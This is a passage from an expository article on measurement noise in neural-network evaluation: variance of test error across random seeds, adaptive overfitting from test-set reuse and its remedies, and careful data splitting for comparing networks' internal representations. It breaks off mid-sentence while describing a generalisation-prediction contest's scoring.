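Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to the variance of test error. Suppose a test set has 100 images and the average error is 10%. If the same ten images are wrong in every run, test error never varies. If 20 images are each wrong in half the runs, independently of one another, the variance is 20 × 0.25 / 100², or 0.0005, and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. If all 100 images are each independently wrong in a tenth of the runs, the standard deviation is 3 points. The usual textbook error bar is calculated as if every image were equally hard, as in this last case, and for the CIFAR-10 networks it overestimates the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

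With the εᵢ taken from the 60,000 runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points after 64 epochs, and the observed value was 0.149. So nearly all the variation in test error is what we would see if each image had a fixed chance of being misclassified, independent of the other images.

Estimating every εᵢ takes many runs, but for problems with two classes Jordan proved a shortcut. It assumes that among the images that, say, 30% of runs label positive, about 30% really are positive, which is roughly true of neural networks. If a share q of runs label an image positive, a run is then wrong about it with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). The variance of the error on that image is q(1 − q), half as much. Averaging over images and dividing by n gives

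Var(test error) ≈ average error / 2n

as long as the networks have nearly the same population error. A classifier with 5% error on 10,000 images should therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points between seeds. Across 511 two-class tasks made from the CIFAR-10 classes, the shortcut accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the standard deviation.

### From test error to population error

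The coin flips average out as the test set grows, and over endless images they would make no difference at all. What would remain is any tendency for some runs to make more errors everywhere. In a finite test set, such a tendency shows up as variance beyond what independent errors produce. On average over possible test sets,

Var(test error) = (1 − 1/n) × Var(population error) + (1/n) × average of ε(1 − ε)

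Rearranging this gives an estimate of the variance in population error:

Var(population error) ≈ n/(n − 1) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For the 64-epoch networks, the standard deviation of population error is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Jordan's unrounded figures give 0.033. The variance in population error (0.033²) is therefore about 20 times smaller than the variance in test error (0.149²), so only about 5% of the variance in test error reflects real differences in quality.

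After 128 epochs, two networks with different seeds gave different answers on 5.19% of the test images, but made about the same number of mistakes. An internal difference between two such networks can therefore affect what they predict without being related to how well either generalises.

### The best five against the worst five

The following calculation is not in Jordan's paper, but it needs only the two standard deviations above. Suppose 200 runs differ only in their seeds and their scores follow a normal curve. The average of the best five will then be about 4.59 standard deviations above the average of the worst five. On the test set that is 4.59 × 0.149, or 0.68 points, which is 68 images in 10,000. The share of this gap that one should expect to find in population accuracy is

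0.033² / 0.149² = 0.049

The expected gap in population accuracy is therefore 0.034 points, or about three images in 10,000.

This is regression to the mean. A network in the top five of 200 is probably slightly better than average, but it was probably also lucky, because networks rarely score that high without luck. That luck doesn't carry over to new images, so the network's score falls back almost to the average. The worst five rise towards the average for the same reason. Training more networks doesn't help, because the gap between the best and worst widens but 95% of it is still due to luck. A larger test set does help, and with 100,000 images, real differences between networks would account for about a third of the variance.

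The ranking carries some information, since a network drawn from the best five would have a lower population error than one drawn from the worst five about 77% of the time. But the difference in population error is so small that an internal measure has very little to explain. Even a measure that tracked population error perfectly would have a correlation with test error of only 0.033 / 0.149, or 0.22, across the 200 networks. Its average would differ between the best five and the worst five by about one standard deviation, and it would vary nearly as much within each group, so a comparison of five against five could easily miss the difference. A realistic measure would do worse. If researchers tried many measures on ten networks, some would separate the two groups by chance.

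Measures computed from activations on the test images may also reflect a network's luck with those particular images, and so correlate with test error but not with population error. It is safer to sort the networks on one set of images, measure their activations on a second and check their accuracy on a third.

The 5% figure applies to fully trained networks that differ only in seed. The 200 networks that Morcos and colleagues studied also differed in learning rate, so more of the spread in their test error may not have been due to chance.

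### Searching for a good seed

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, concluded by contrast that some seeds are "intrinsically better" than others. Picard trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, for about 30 seconds each, and test accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Across 500 longer runs, it ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%. On ImageNet, with 50 seeds for each of three networks that started from pretrained weights, the gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.4 to 0.5 points. Picard pointed out that computer vision researchers widely treat gaps of this size as significant.

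The warning about published results is sound, but the conclusion about seeds does not follow, because the scores for each dataset came from a single test set. The extreme seeds are also not unusual. The standard deviation in the large search was 0.23 points, and 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would typically span about 1.8 points, which is the range Picard found. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the networks, since the runs were short, but measuring how much would require a second set of test images.

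Seeds are also probably not good or bad in themselves. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training, kept the seed the same, and found that the network's answers changed on 5.14% of test images after 128 epochs, almost as many as with an entirely new seed. Fixing only part of the randomness also does little to reduce the variation. Over 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.158 points when only the initial weights varied, and 0.160 when the order of the data and the random changes to the images varied too. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found a similar result in a 2025 experiment on language models with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order did, and 0.0082 when both did. Giving two networks the same initial weights therefore does not remove chance from a comparison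 between them.

Seeds can also distort claims about training speed. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a large image generator trained with the luckiest seed took 1 million steps to reach the quality score that it reached after 2 million with the unluckiest. For a smaller generator, training with the luckiest seed was 1.25 times as fast. A 1.3-fold speed-up measured from one run of each method might therefore be due to the seed alone.

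### When the difference is real

Jordan also found cases in which separate runs do produce better and worse networks. In this table the last column follows from the other two:

| Networks | Standard deviation of test error | Estimated standard deviation of population error | Share of the variance that is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
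| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 8% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

After short training, most of the difference in test error between runs is real, presumably because some runs are further along than others when training stops. Too high a learning rate also produces real differences. In 1,000 runs at each of 13 learning rates, a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the least variation. Doubling that rate raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but increased the estimated variance in population error fivefold. Jordan conjectured that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that does not produce real differences between runs.

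The two BERT models were each fine-tuned (trained further after their initial training) 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For BERT-base, the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. BERT-large is unstable in this kind of training, and some of its runs were much worse than others on both sets. Rerunning the training and keeping the network with the best validation score therefore makes sense for BERT-large, but for BERT-base it mostly selects a network that happens to suit the validation set.

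Distribution shift is the remaining exception. The 1,000 ImageNet networks had nearly the same population error on ordinary photographs. This was also true on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images meant to match the original, where the standard deviation was 0.071 points. The standard deviation was larger on three sets that differ systematically from the training images: 0.179 points on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, 50 runs would typically include two networks whose error on drawings differs by more than a point.

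These real differences are largely specific to each image set and do not reflect a general ability to handle unfamiliar images. Accuracy on ImageNet-R correlated weakly with accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch (R² = 0.14), probably because both contain many sketches. For every other pair of image sets R² was below 0.01, so a network that was better than its siblings on drawings was no better on ObjectNet. A comparison of networks that generalise well and badly out of distribution therefore needs to specify which distribution shift it means.

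Networks with the same test error can also differ in other properties. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. For each network, they measured the share of 100 test images for which a program could prove that no change below a certain size would alter the network's answer. At one size, the average share was 54.3% and the standard deviation between seeds was 28.9 points, while accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057. When they split the 100 images in half, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation above 0.96, so the differences between networks were not due to the choice of images. On photographs of Mars, this correlation was much weaker.

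### Language models

Language models add another source of chance because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise, which can also include the effect of the training seed, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a test on the same questions reveals only the prediction noise. Suppose model A always answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B always answers 52. There is no prediction noise, but another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

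Wang recommends comparing two models question by question, so that only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the result. If there are 100 of these and the models are equally good, the gap between their scores will typically be about 10 questions, the square root of 100. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a gap in overall scores must be about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

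Few groups can afford to train a large language model many times. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights. Their final scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, and 2.04 points on COPA, which has 100. Since test error on average varies more than population error, the standard deviation of population error on HellaSwag was probably no larger than 0.12 points. Smaller models can vary more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports that random initialisation or data order can shift the benchmark scores of models with 1.3 billion parameters by 2 to 4 points, but these shifts include both chance and real differences.

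Models with similar scores again gave different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent between seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about halfway between chance and perfect. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that disagreement falls in proportion to model size raised to a power between −0.08 and −0.20, so making models ten times larger reduces it by only 17% to 37%. Disagreement was greater on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

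Unstable training produces real differences in test error too. The only two of the fifty *PolyPythias* runs that stood out in accuracy were also the only two with sudden spikes in training loss. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were smaller than the gap between these seeds. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model began answering "unknown". The researchers attribute this real change in behaviour to a shift in the model's default answer, not to a loss of reasoning ability.

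Sometimes the runs fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. They also made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, randomly reset the last attention layer and output layer of each, and trained the copies further on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of copies scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With a gap this wide, luck on individual questions cannot put many networks in the wrong group, so an internal comparison of successes and failures compares networks that really differ in performance.

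## What happens when one test set is used many times

A researcher who tests one network on fresh images gets an unbiased estimate of its population error. But when researchers compare networks, they usually test hundreds on the same images and use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so their choices gradually come to fit those images. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no network is trained on the test set.

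### Networks chosen in advance

Suppose first that researchers choose k networks before seeing any scores on the n test images. For one network, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results strays from its expected value, gives

P(test error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

where "off" means different from the population error. The chance that at least one of the k networks is off by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate chances. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, therefore multiply by k:

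P(at least one test error is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · e^(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk one is prepared to take, and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

For 200 networks, 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, ε is √(ln(8,000) / 20,000), or 0.021. So with 95% confidence, all 200 test errors are within 2.1 percentage points of the population errors. The margin is 1.4 points for a single network and only 3.0 points for a million, because k, the number of networks, appears inside a logarithm.

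The bound is loose for accurate networks because it allows for error rates near 50%. For 200 networks with error rates of about 5%, a normal approximation gives a margin of 0.8 percentage points, which is still several times the spread between fully trained runs that differ only in their seeds. The bound can therefore guarantee that all the scores are roughly right, but not that they rank such runs correctly.

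### When earlier scores guide later choices

The calculation assumes that the networks do not depend on the test set. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that breaks this assumption. The task has two classes, and the attacker knows nothing about the images. The attacker submits k random lists of labels and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final submission gives each image the label that most of the kept lists give it.

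With 10,000 images, random lists score 50% on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the kept lists average about 50.4%. This small advantage on these images is pure luck, but a majority vote combines the advantages of all the kept lists into a larger one. If the attacker starts with 200 lists and keeps 100, the final submission should score about 53.2%, which is 3.2 points above its true accuracy of 50% and already outside the margin of 2.1 points. Starting with 5,000 lists, it should score about 65%, although the margin for 5,000 networks chosen in advance is only 2.5 points. The inflation grows in proportion to √(k/n), without the logarithm.

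The bound fails because the final submission depends on which lists the attacker kept. There are 2^200 ways to keep some of 200 lists, and a valid bound has to cover all of them. Replacing k with 2^200 gives a margin of 8.4 points, which is correct but much less useful.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the score on the leaderboard (a competition's public ranking). The final submission's leaderboard score was strongly inflated, but the submission did no better than guessing on the other 8,000 labels.

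Ordinary data analysis can accidentally inflate a test score, much as submitting random labels does. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who tries to be careful. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. The analyst keeps only the attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then builds a classifier by letting the 500 with the strongest training correlations vote. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst's mistake was to check individual attributes on the test set and then use the same set to check the classifier built from them.

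### Two remedies: the reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put a program, Thresholdout, between the analyst and the test set, which they call a holdout set. Thresholdout compares each classifier's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout set. If the two are within a threshold of, say, 4 points, it returns the training accuracy. For a classifier with 72% training accuracy and 70% holdout accuracy, it returns 72%, and the analyst learns only that the two figures roughly agree. If training accuracy is 80% and holdout accuracy is 70%, it returns 70% plus a little random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that no answer depends much on any single holdout example.

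The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that draw on the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented nearly all the overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. But they used less noise than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover these results.

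This method is awkward to use with modern image classifiers. If a network has 100% training accuracy and 94% test accuracy, the 6-point gap exceeds a 4-point threshold every time, so each question would use up some of the budget. The proof allows any first estimate in place of training accuracy, so a researcher could use accuracy on a separate validation set.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which works without added noise, reports a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Suppose the lowest error so far is 6.0% and the margin is 0.5 points. If a submission has 5.8% error, the Ladder reports 6.0%, so the submitter can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. If a submission has 5.3% error, the Ladder rounds to the nearest multiple of the margin and reports 5.5%.

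Error can improve by half a point only a limited number of times before it reaches zero, so few sequences of answers are possible. The set of all submissions they could lead to is therefore small enough for the earlier kind of bound. With a suitable margin, the error in the best announced score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it again depends on k only through its logarithm. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ranking hardly changed.

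Later work found weaknesses. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that participants can severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the test set is small. A more basic problem for internal comparisons is that the Ladder gives an accurate score only for the best submission so far, while sorting 200 networks requires a score for each one.

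### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years, mostly without any such protection. (For ImageNet, these are the public validation images, which most papers use for testing.) To see what damage this had done, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection that the original images came from, and 10,000 for ImageNet from the photo site Flickr. A preliminary report, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had covered 30 models.

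Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The change has three possible sources:

old test error − new test error = (old test error − old population error) + (old population error − new population error) + (new population error − new test error)

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting. The second is the change in difficulty between the old and new image sources. The third is chance, which accounts for only about 1 point at 95% confidence.

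A single model's results can't separate the first two, but a comparison of many models can help. If years of tuning had fitted the old test images, later improvements on them should have carried over only partly. In fact they grew. On CIFAR-10, the relationship was

new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

so a gain of 1 point on the old images went with a gain of about 1.7 on the new ones. The best model's lead over a 110-layer ResNet rose from 4.9 points to 10.3. On ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Few models moved more than a place or two in the rankings.

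Harder images alone could produce such slopes. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill. In this model, making every image harder by the same amount lowers Φ⁻¹(accuracy) equally for all classifiers, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers listed in their main text, this quantity falls by between 0.42 and 0.47, although the classifiers' original accuracies range from 85.6% to 98.4%. These drops are close to what a change in difficulty would produce without adaptive overfitting.

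They also demonstrated how easily difficulty can change. Online workers had looked at candidate ImageNet photographs and selected those that belonged to a given class. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same candidates, all correctly labelled, that differed in how many workers had selected each image:

| Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
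| --- | --- |
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The study can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's old score by the same amount. But Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that accuracy fell by a comparable amount for methods that predate ImageNet, which nobody could have developed by tuning on its images. It is therefore unlikely that tuning inflated every model's score by a large amount.

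### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test of adaptive overfitting, because the organisers normally split one set of examples at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition and may adapt to them, but they see their private scores, which decide the winner, only after it ends. Neither part should be harder, so consistently better public scores point to adaptive overfitting.

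Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely, even in one with 35,247 submissions. The gaps were sometimes larger among the top tenth of submissions, but typically no more than about 1 point. Five competitions had large average gaps. One had not split its data randomly, and the others had very small test sets or a test set that came from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

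They did find traces of overfitting when they calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top submissions, and least common among each team's first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but similar submissions could account for part of it, because chance affects their scores in similar ways and the calculation treats them as independent.

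The effect is sometimes obvious. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. However, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

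### Why the damage is usually small

One explanation is that researchers behave a little like the Ladder. If they ignore small gains and build only on clear improvements, they learn little about the individual test images.

Networks also tend to make similar mistakes, which limits the harm from reusing a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When two networks fail on the same images, an unusually easy test set raises both scores, so testing the second network adds little to the risk that at least one score is far from the network's true accuracy. In the extreme case, testing 200 copies of one network carries no more risk than testing a single copy.

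The usual bound adds up the networks' risks of a misleading score as if they never overlapped. Calculated exactly for networks with 75.6% accuracy, it allows 257,397 networks to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before the risk that any score is off by more than 1 point reaches 5%. Accounting for similarity between the networks multiplies that number by about four. Mania and colleagues get a far larger improvement by adding an assumption about how mistakes are distributed, but Arora and Zhang consider that assumption difficult to verify.

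The number of classes also matters. A random list of labels is right about half the time with two classes and a thousandth of the time with 1,000, so its score gives much less information about the correct labels when there are more classes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the number of scores an attacker needs to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. The paper's best attack on ImageNet used a good classifier to narrow down the likely labels for each image, but still needed 5,000 scores to gain about 3 points. Arora and Zhang object that the proof relies on an unnatural distribution of data, which leaves its relevance to real images unclear.

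Arora and Zhang's own approach does not require knowing how often anyone has used the test set. They imagine an expert who knows only what was known when the test set was created, and count the bits this expert would need to reproduce a network's training. A description of b bits can specify at most 2^b training recipes, so the bound for networks chosen in advance applies with 2^b in place of k. They describe a 152-layer ResNet in 426 bits. The correct label was missing from the network's top five predictions on 4.49% of the ImageNet test images, and the bound puts its population error at no more than 7.39%. For DenseNet-264, another image classifier, the figures are 5.29% and 8.08%. The bounds show that both networks perform well on new images, but they are too loose to establish which is better.

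### Tuning on the test set deliberately

None of these studies controlled how much researchers had tuned on the test data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) controlled this in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They note that tuning on test data is common in published work. Many benchmarks keep their official test labels secret, so researchers often use the public validation data both to choose settings and to report results. The developers of BERT, for instance, picked the best of several random restarts in this way.

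The study used five benchmarks: MNIST-1D (a simplified version of the handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and three language tasks. The task in RTE is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical. Fregonara and colleagues did 30 runs for each of eight architectures on each benchmark. In every run they split the data anew into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters and seeds. They trained 7,200 networks per benchmark and 36,000 in all.

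They then picked the network with the best validation accuracy and the one with the best test accuracy from the same 30. The inflation is the difference between the two networks' test accuracies. The averages below follow from the results for each architecture:

| Benchmark | Average inflation (points) | Average standard deviation between runs (points) | Architectures with inflation below the standard deviation | Changes in the ranking of architectures |
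| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST-1D | 1.13 | 2.18 | 8 of 8 | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 8 of 8 | none |
| RTE | 1.80 | 2.26 | 7 of 8 | none |
| MRPC | 1.28 | 1.34 | 4 of 8 | one neighbouring pair swapped |
| CoLA | 0.62 | 0.88 | 8 of 8 | one neighbouring pair swapped |

The inflation was smaller than the run-to-run variation in 35 of 40 cases. The largest ratio of inflation to variation was 1.25, for DistilBERT, a small language model, on RTE. On CIFAR-10, selecting on the test set and selecting on validation data led to the same network in almost half the runs. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on Recht and colleagues' new images, those picked on the test set were no more accurate than those picked on validation data.

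Inflation can look more harmless than it is when compared with the standard deviation. Run-to-run variation can raise or lower the score and shrinks when averaged over runs, while inflation only raises the score. The average accuracy of a CIFAR-10 architecture over 30 runs is uncertain by only about 0.05 points, so an inflation of 0.12 points is clearly real.

Rankings mostly held because tuning on the test set raised all the architectures' scores by similar amounts. The winner was the same on every benchmark, and the two pairs that swapped places differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, well within the variation between runs. This holds only if all the architectures are tuned on the test set. When one was tuned on the test set and the others on validation data, it overtook at least one of them in 18 of 40 cases. Fregonara and colleagues do not recommend tuning on the test set, but they argue that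 researchers who do it should say so, since their results can then still be compared with one another.

The rankings are also averages over 30 runs, whereas published comparisons often use one. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set reversed between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of architectures, depending on the benchmark. This is more than the averaged rankings suggest, but fewer than the 2.5 to 7.2 pairs whose order differed between two ordinary runs. The CIFAR-10 ranking is weak evidence because most of its architectures were so far apart that even unfair tuning changed the position of only one.

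The main limitation, which Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, is that random search is a weak form of adaptation. It picks all 30 combinations of settings without looking at any scores, and only the final choice depends on the test set. Theory also predicts little inflation when networks are chosen in advance like this. Someone who adjusts settings by hand after each result, or uses a search program that learns from earlier scores, could overfit the test set more. The study is therefore reassuring about a common practice, but it does not test the pessimistic theory of adaptive choices.

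### Three ways test images enter an internal comparison

Researchers who compare networks' internal representations may use the same test images to sort the networks by how well they generalise, to compute a measure of their representations, and to judge whether that measure works.

The preserved rankings of architectures offer little reassurance for sorting runs that differ only in their seeds. The eight CIFAR-10 architectures ranged from 92.3% to 95.4%, and most neighbours in the ranking were at least 0.25 points apart, so an inflation of about 0.1 points, similar for all of them, was unlikely to reorder many. Fully trained runs that differ only in their seeds are much closer together than that. They also make similar mistakes, so they share most of their luck on the test set, but this doesn't make their order more reliable, because shared luck shifts all their scores together and the remaining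 differences are mostly due to luck they don't share.

A measure computed from the same test images is also affected by each network's luck with them. Suppose the measure is how well a network's last hidden layer separates the classes. If a network happens to get several borderline test images right, it has placed them on the correct side of the boundary, so the classes will look better separated in those images. Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem in their ablation study by computing the area under the curve from training images. Luck with the test images does not affect a measure computed that way, so the noise in test error tends to hide a real correlation between the measure and test error and does not create a false one.

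That protection disappears if researchers try many measures and report the best. Among 200 networks, the correlation between test error and an irrelevant measure has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If researchers try 40 independent, irrelevant measures, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.17, not far below the 0.22 that a perfect measure would reach among fully trained CIFAR-10 runs. Choosing the layer, images or summary statistic after seeing the results has the same effect as trying more measures.

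### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this problem circular analysis or "double dipping". It means using the same data to select what to analyse and then to test it, a practice Kriegeskorte and colleagues criticised in 2009. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example close to sorting networks by test error. Researchers record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their earlier activity, and those that started low seem to have risen while those that started high seem to have fallen. Regression to the mean would produce this result even if the manipulation had no effect.

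Choosing where to look after seeing the data is another way of reusing it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study whose researchers openly chose their time windows after inspecting the recordings. It also notes that researchers often alternate between looking and testing for months, until they lose track of which came first. Adjusting the window to the data is attractive because it can reveal real effects that a window fixed in advance would miss, as Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020) explain in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*. Someone comparing networks has the same reason to look through every layer before deciding which one to report.

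The two standard solutions are to select cases using independent data or to analyse every case. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, mentions selecting brain regions with independent data but instead analyses the whole brain. Most of the regions that selection would have picked were absent from the networks of connected regions it found. For neural networks, the equivalent is to analyse all 200 instead of the best and worst five. This avoids selecting extreme cases, but the same chance variation can still affect both the measure and the test error if they come from the same images, so separate data are still necessary.

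### Separate data for sorting, measuring and confirming

Blum and Hardt took this approach to competition results. They picked the ten submissions with the best public scores, then used the private data to test whether the leader was really better than the other nine. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the submissions ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it. The same idea extends to internal measures:

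1. Before looking at any results, divide the held-out images at random into three sets. With 10,000 images, these might contain 4,000, 2,000 and 4,000.
2. Rank the networks by their error on the first set, and fix the groups to compare.
3. Compute the internal measure from activations on the second set.
4. Use the third set once, to check whether the groups really differ in accuracy and whether the measure tracks the accuracy of individual networks.

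Testing on separate images guards against choosing a measure that suits only the original images by chance, but the measure may still happen to suit these particular networks. Researchers who want to try many measures should therefore divide the networks too, using 100 to choose the measure, the layer and any other settings, then testing that one choice on the other 100. Contests that judge measures on held-out tasks take this precaution further.

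The drawback is that smaller sets are noisier. For 200 fully trained CIFAR-10 runs that differ only in their seeds, Jordan's figures imply that the best five and the worst five would differ by about 1.06 points on the 4,000 images used for sorting. The expected difference on the last 4,000 is about 0.02 points, roughly a seventh of its standard error. The researchers would most likely find no difference in the confirmation step and would know not to look for a cause. If the runs had stopped after 4 epochs, about 70% of the difference should remain on the last 4,000 images, and comparing the two groups' internal representations would make sense.

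## Contests to predict generalisation from internal measures

Comparing the best five networks with the worst five uses only ten of the 200. A measure that tracks generalisation should put all 200 roughly in order, and should keep working when the architecture or dataset changes. In 2018, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues predicted the generalisation gap from how far training images lie from a network's decision boundaries. *Fantastic Generalization Measures* reported a much larger comparison a year later. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues argued that a measure should work in every training environment, not just on average.

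Few researchers can afford thousands of training runs. In Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a contest at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, the organisers trained the networks, so each team only had to write a program that computed a measure.

### Eight tasks

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe the rules. A team's program received a trained network and its training images, and returned a number that was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. It had no test images and about five minutes per network. The networks came in eight groups, or tasks (there was no Task 3):

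| Task | Architecture | Images | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | public |
| 2 | Network-in-Network | SVHN (house numbers) | public |
| 4 | Fully convolutional, batch normalisation | CINIC-10 (ten classes) | development |
| 5 | As Task 4, no batch normalisation | CINIC-10 | development |
| 6 | Network-in-Network | Oxford Flowers (102 classes) | final |
| 7 | Network-in-Network, extra dense layers | Oxford Pets (37 classes) | final |
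| 8 | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | final |
| 9 | Network-in-Network | CIFAR-10, randomly flipped and cropped | final |

Networks in the same task differed in settings such as depth, batch size, dropout and weight decay. Nearly all of the 550 networks in the contest had close to 100% training accuracy, so ranking them by generalisation gap is almost the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) point out in *Input margins can predict generalization too*. Some networks with the same architecture and regularisation differed by up to 20 points in test accuracy, so chance in the choice of test images affects these comparisons much less than comparisons between seeds. But each combination of settings appeared only once, so the contest did not test whether a measure can rank networks that differ only in their seeds.

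Teams could download the public tasks, including the test errors. On the development tasks, they could make up to five submissions a day and saw only their scores. Scores on the final tasks decided the winner. The draft rules allowed one final submission, but *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2020) reports that teams could make a limited number and learned their scores only after the contest ended.

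### Scoring by conditional mutual information

The contest score, conditional mutual information, is the one that *Fantastic Generalization Measures* used to look for cause. For each pair of networks, let V_g be +1 if the first has the larger gap and −1 if it has the smaller, and let V_μ be the corresponding sign for the measure. The mutual information between the two signs is

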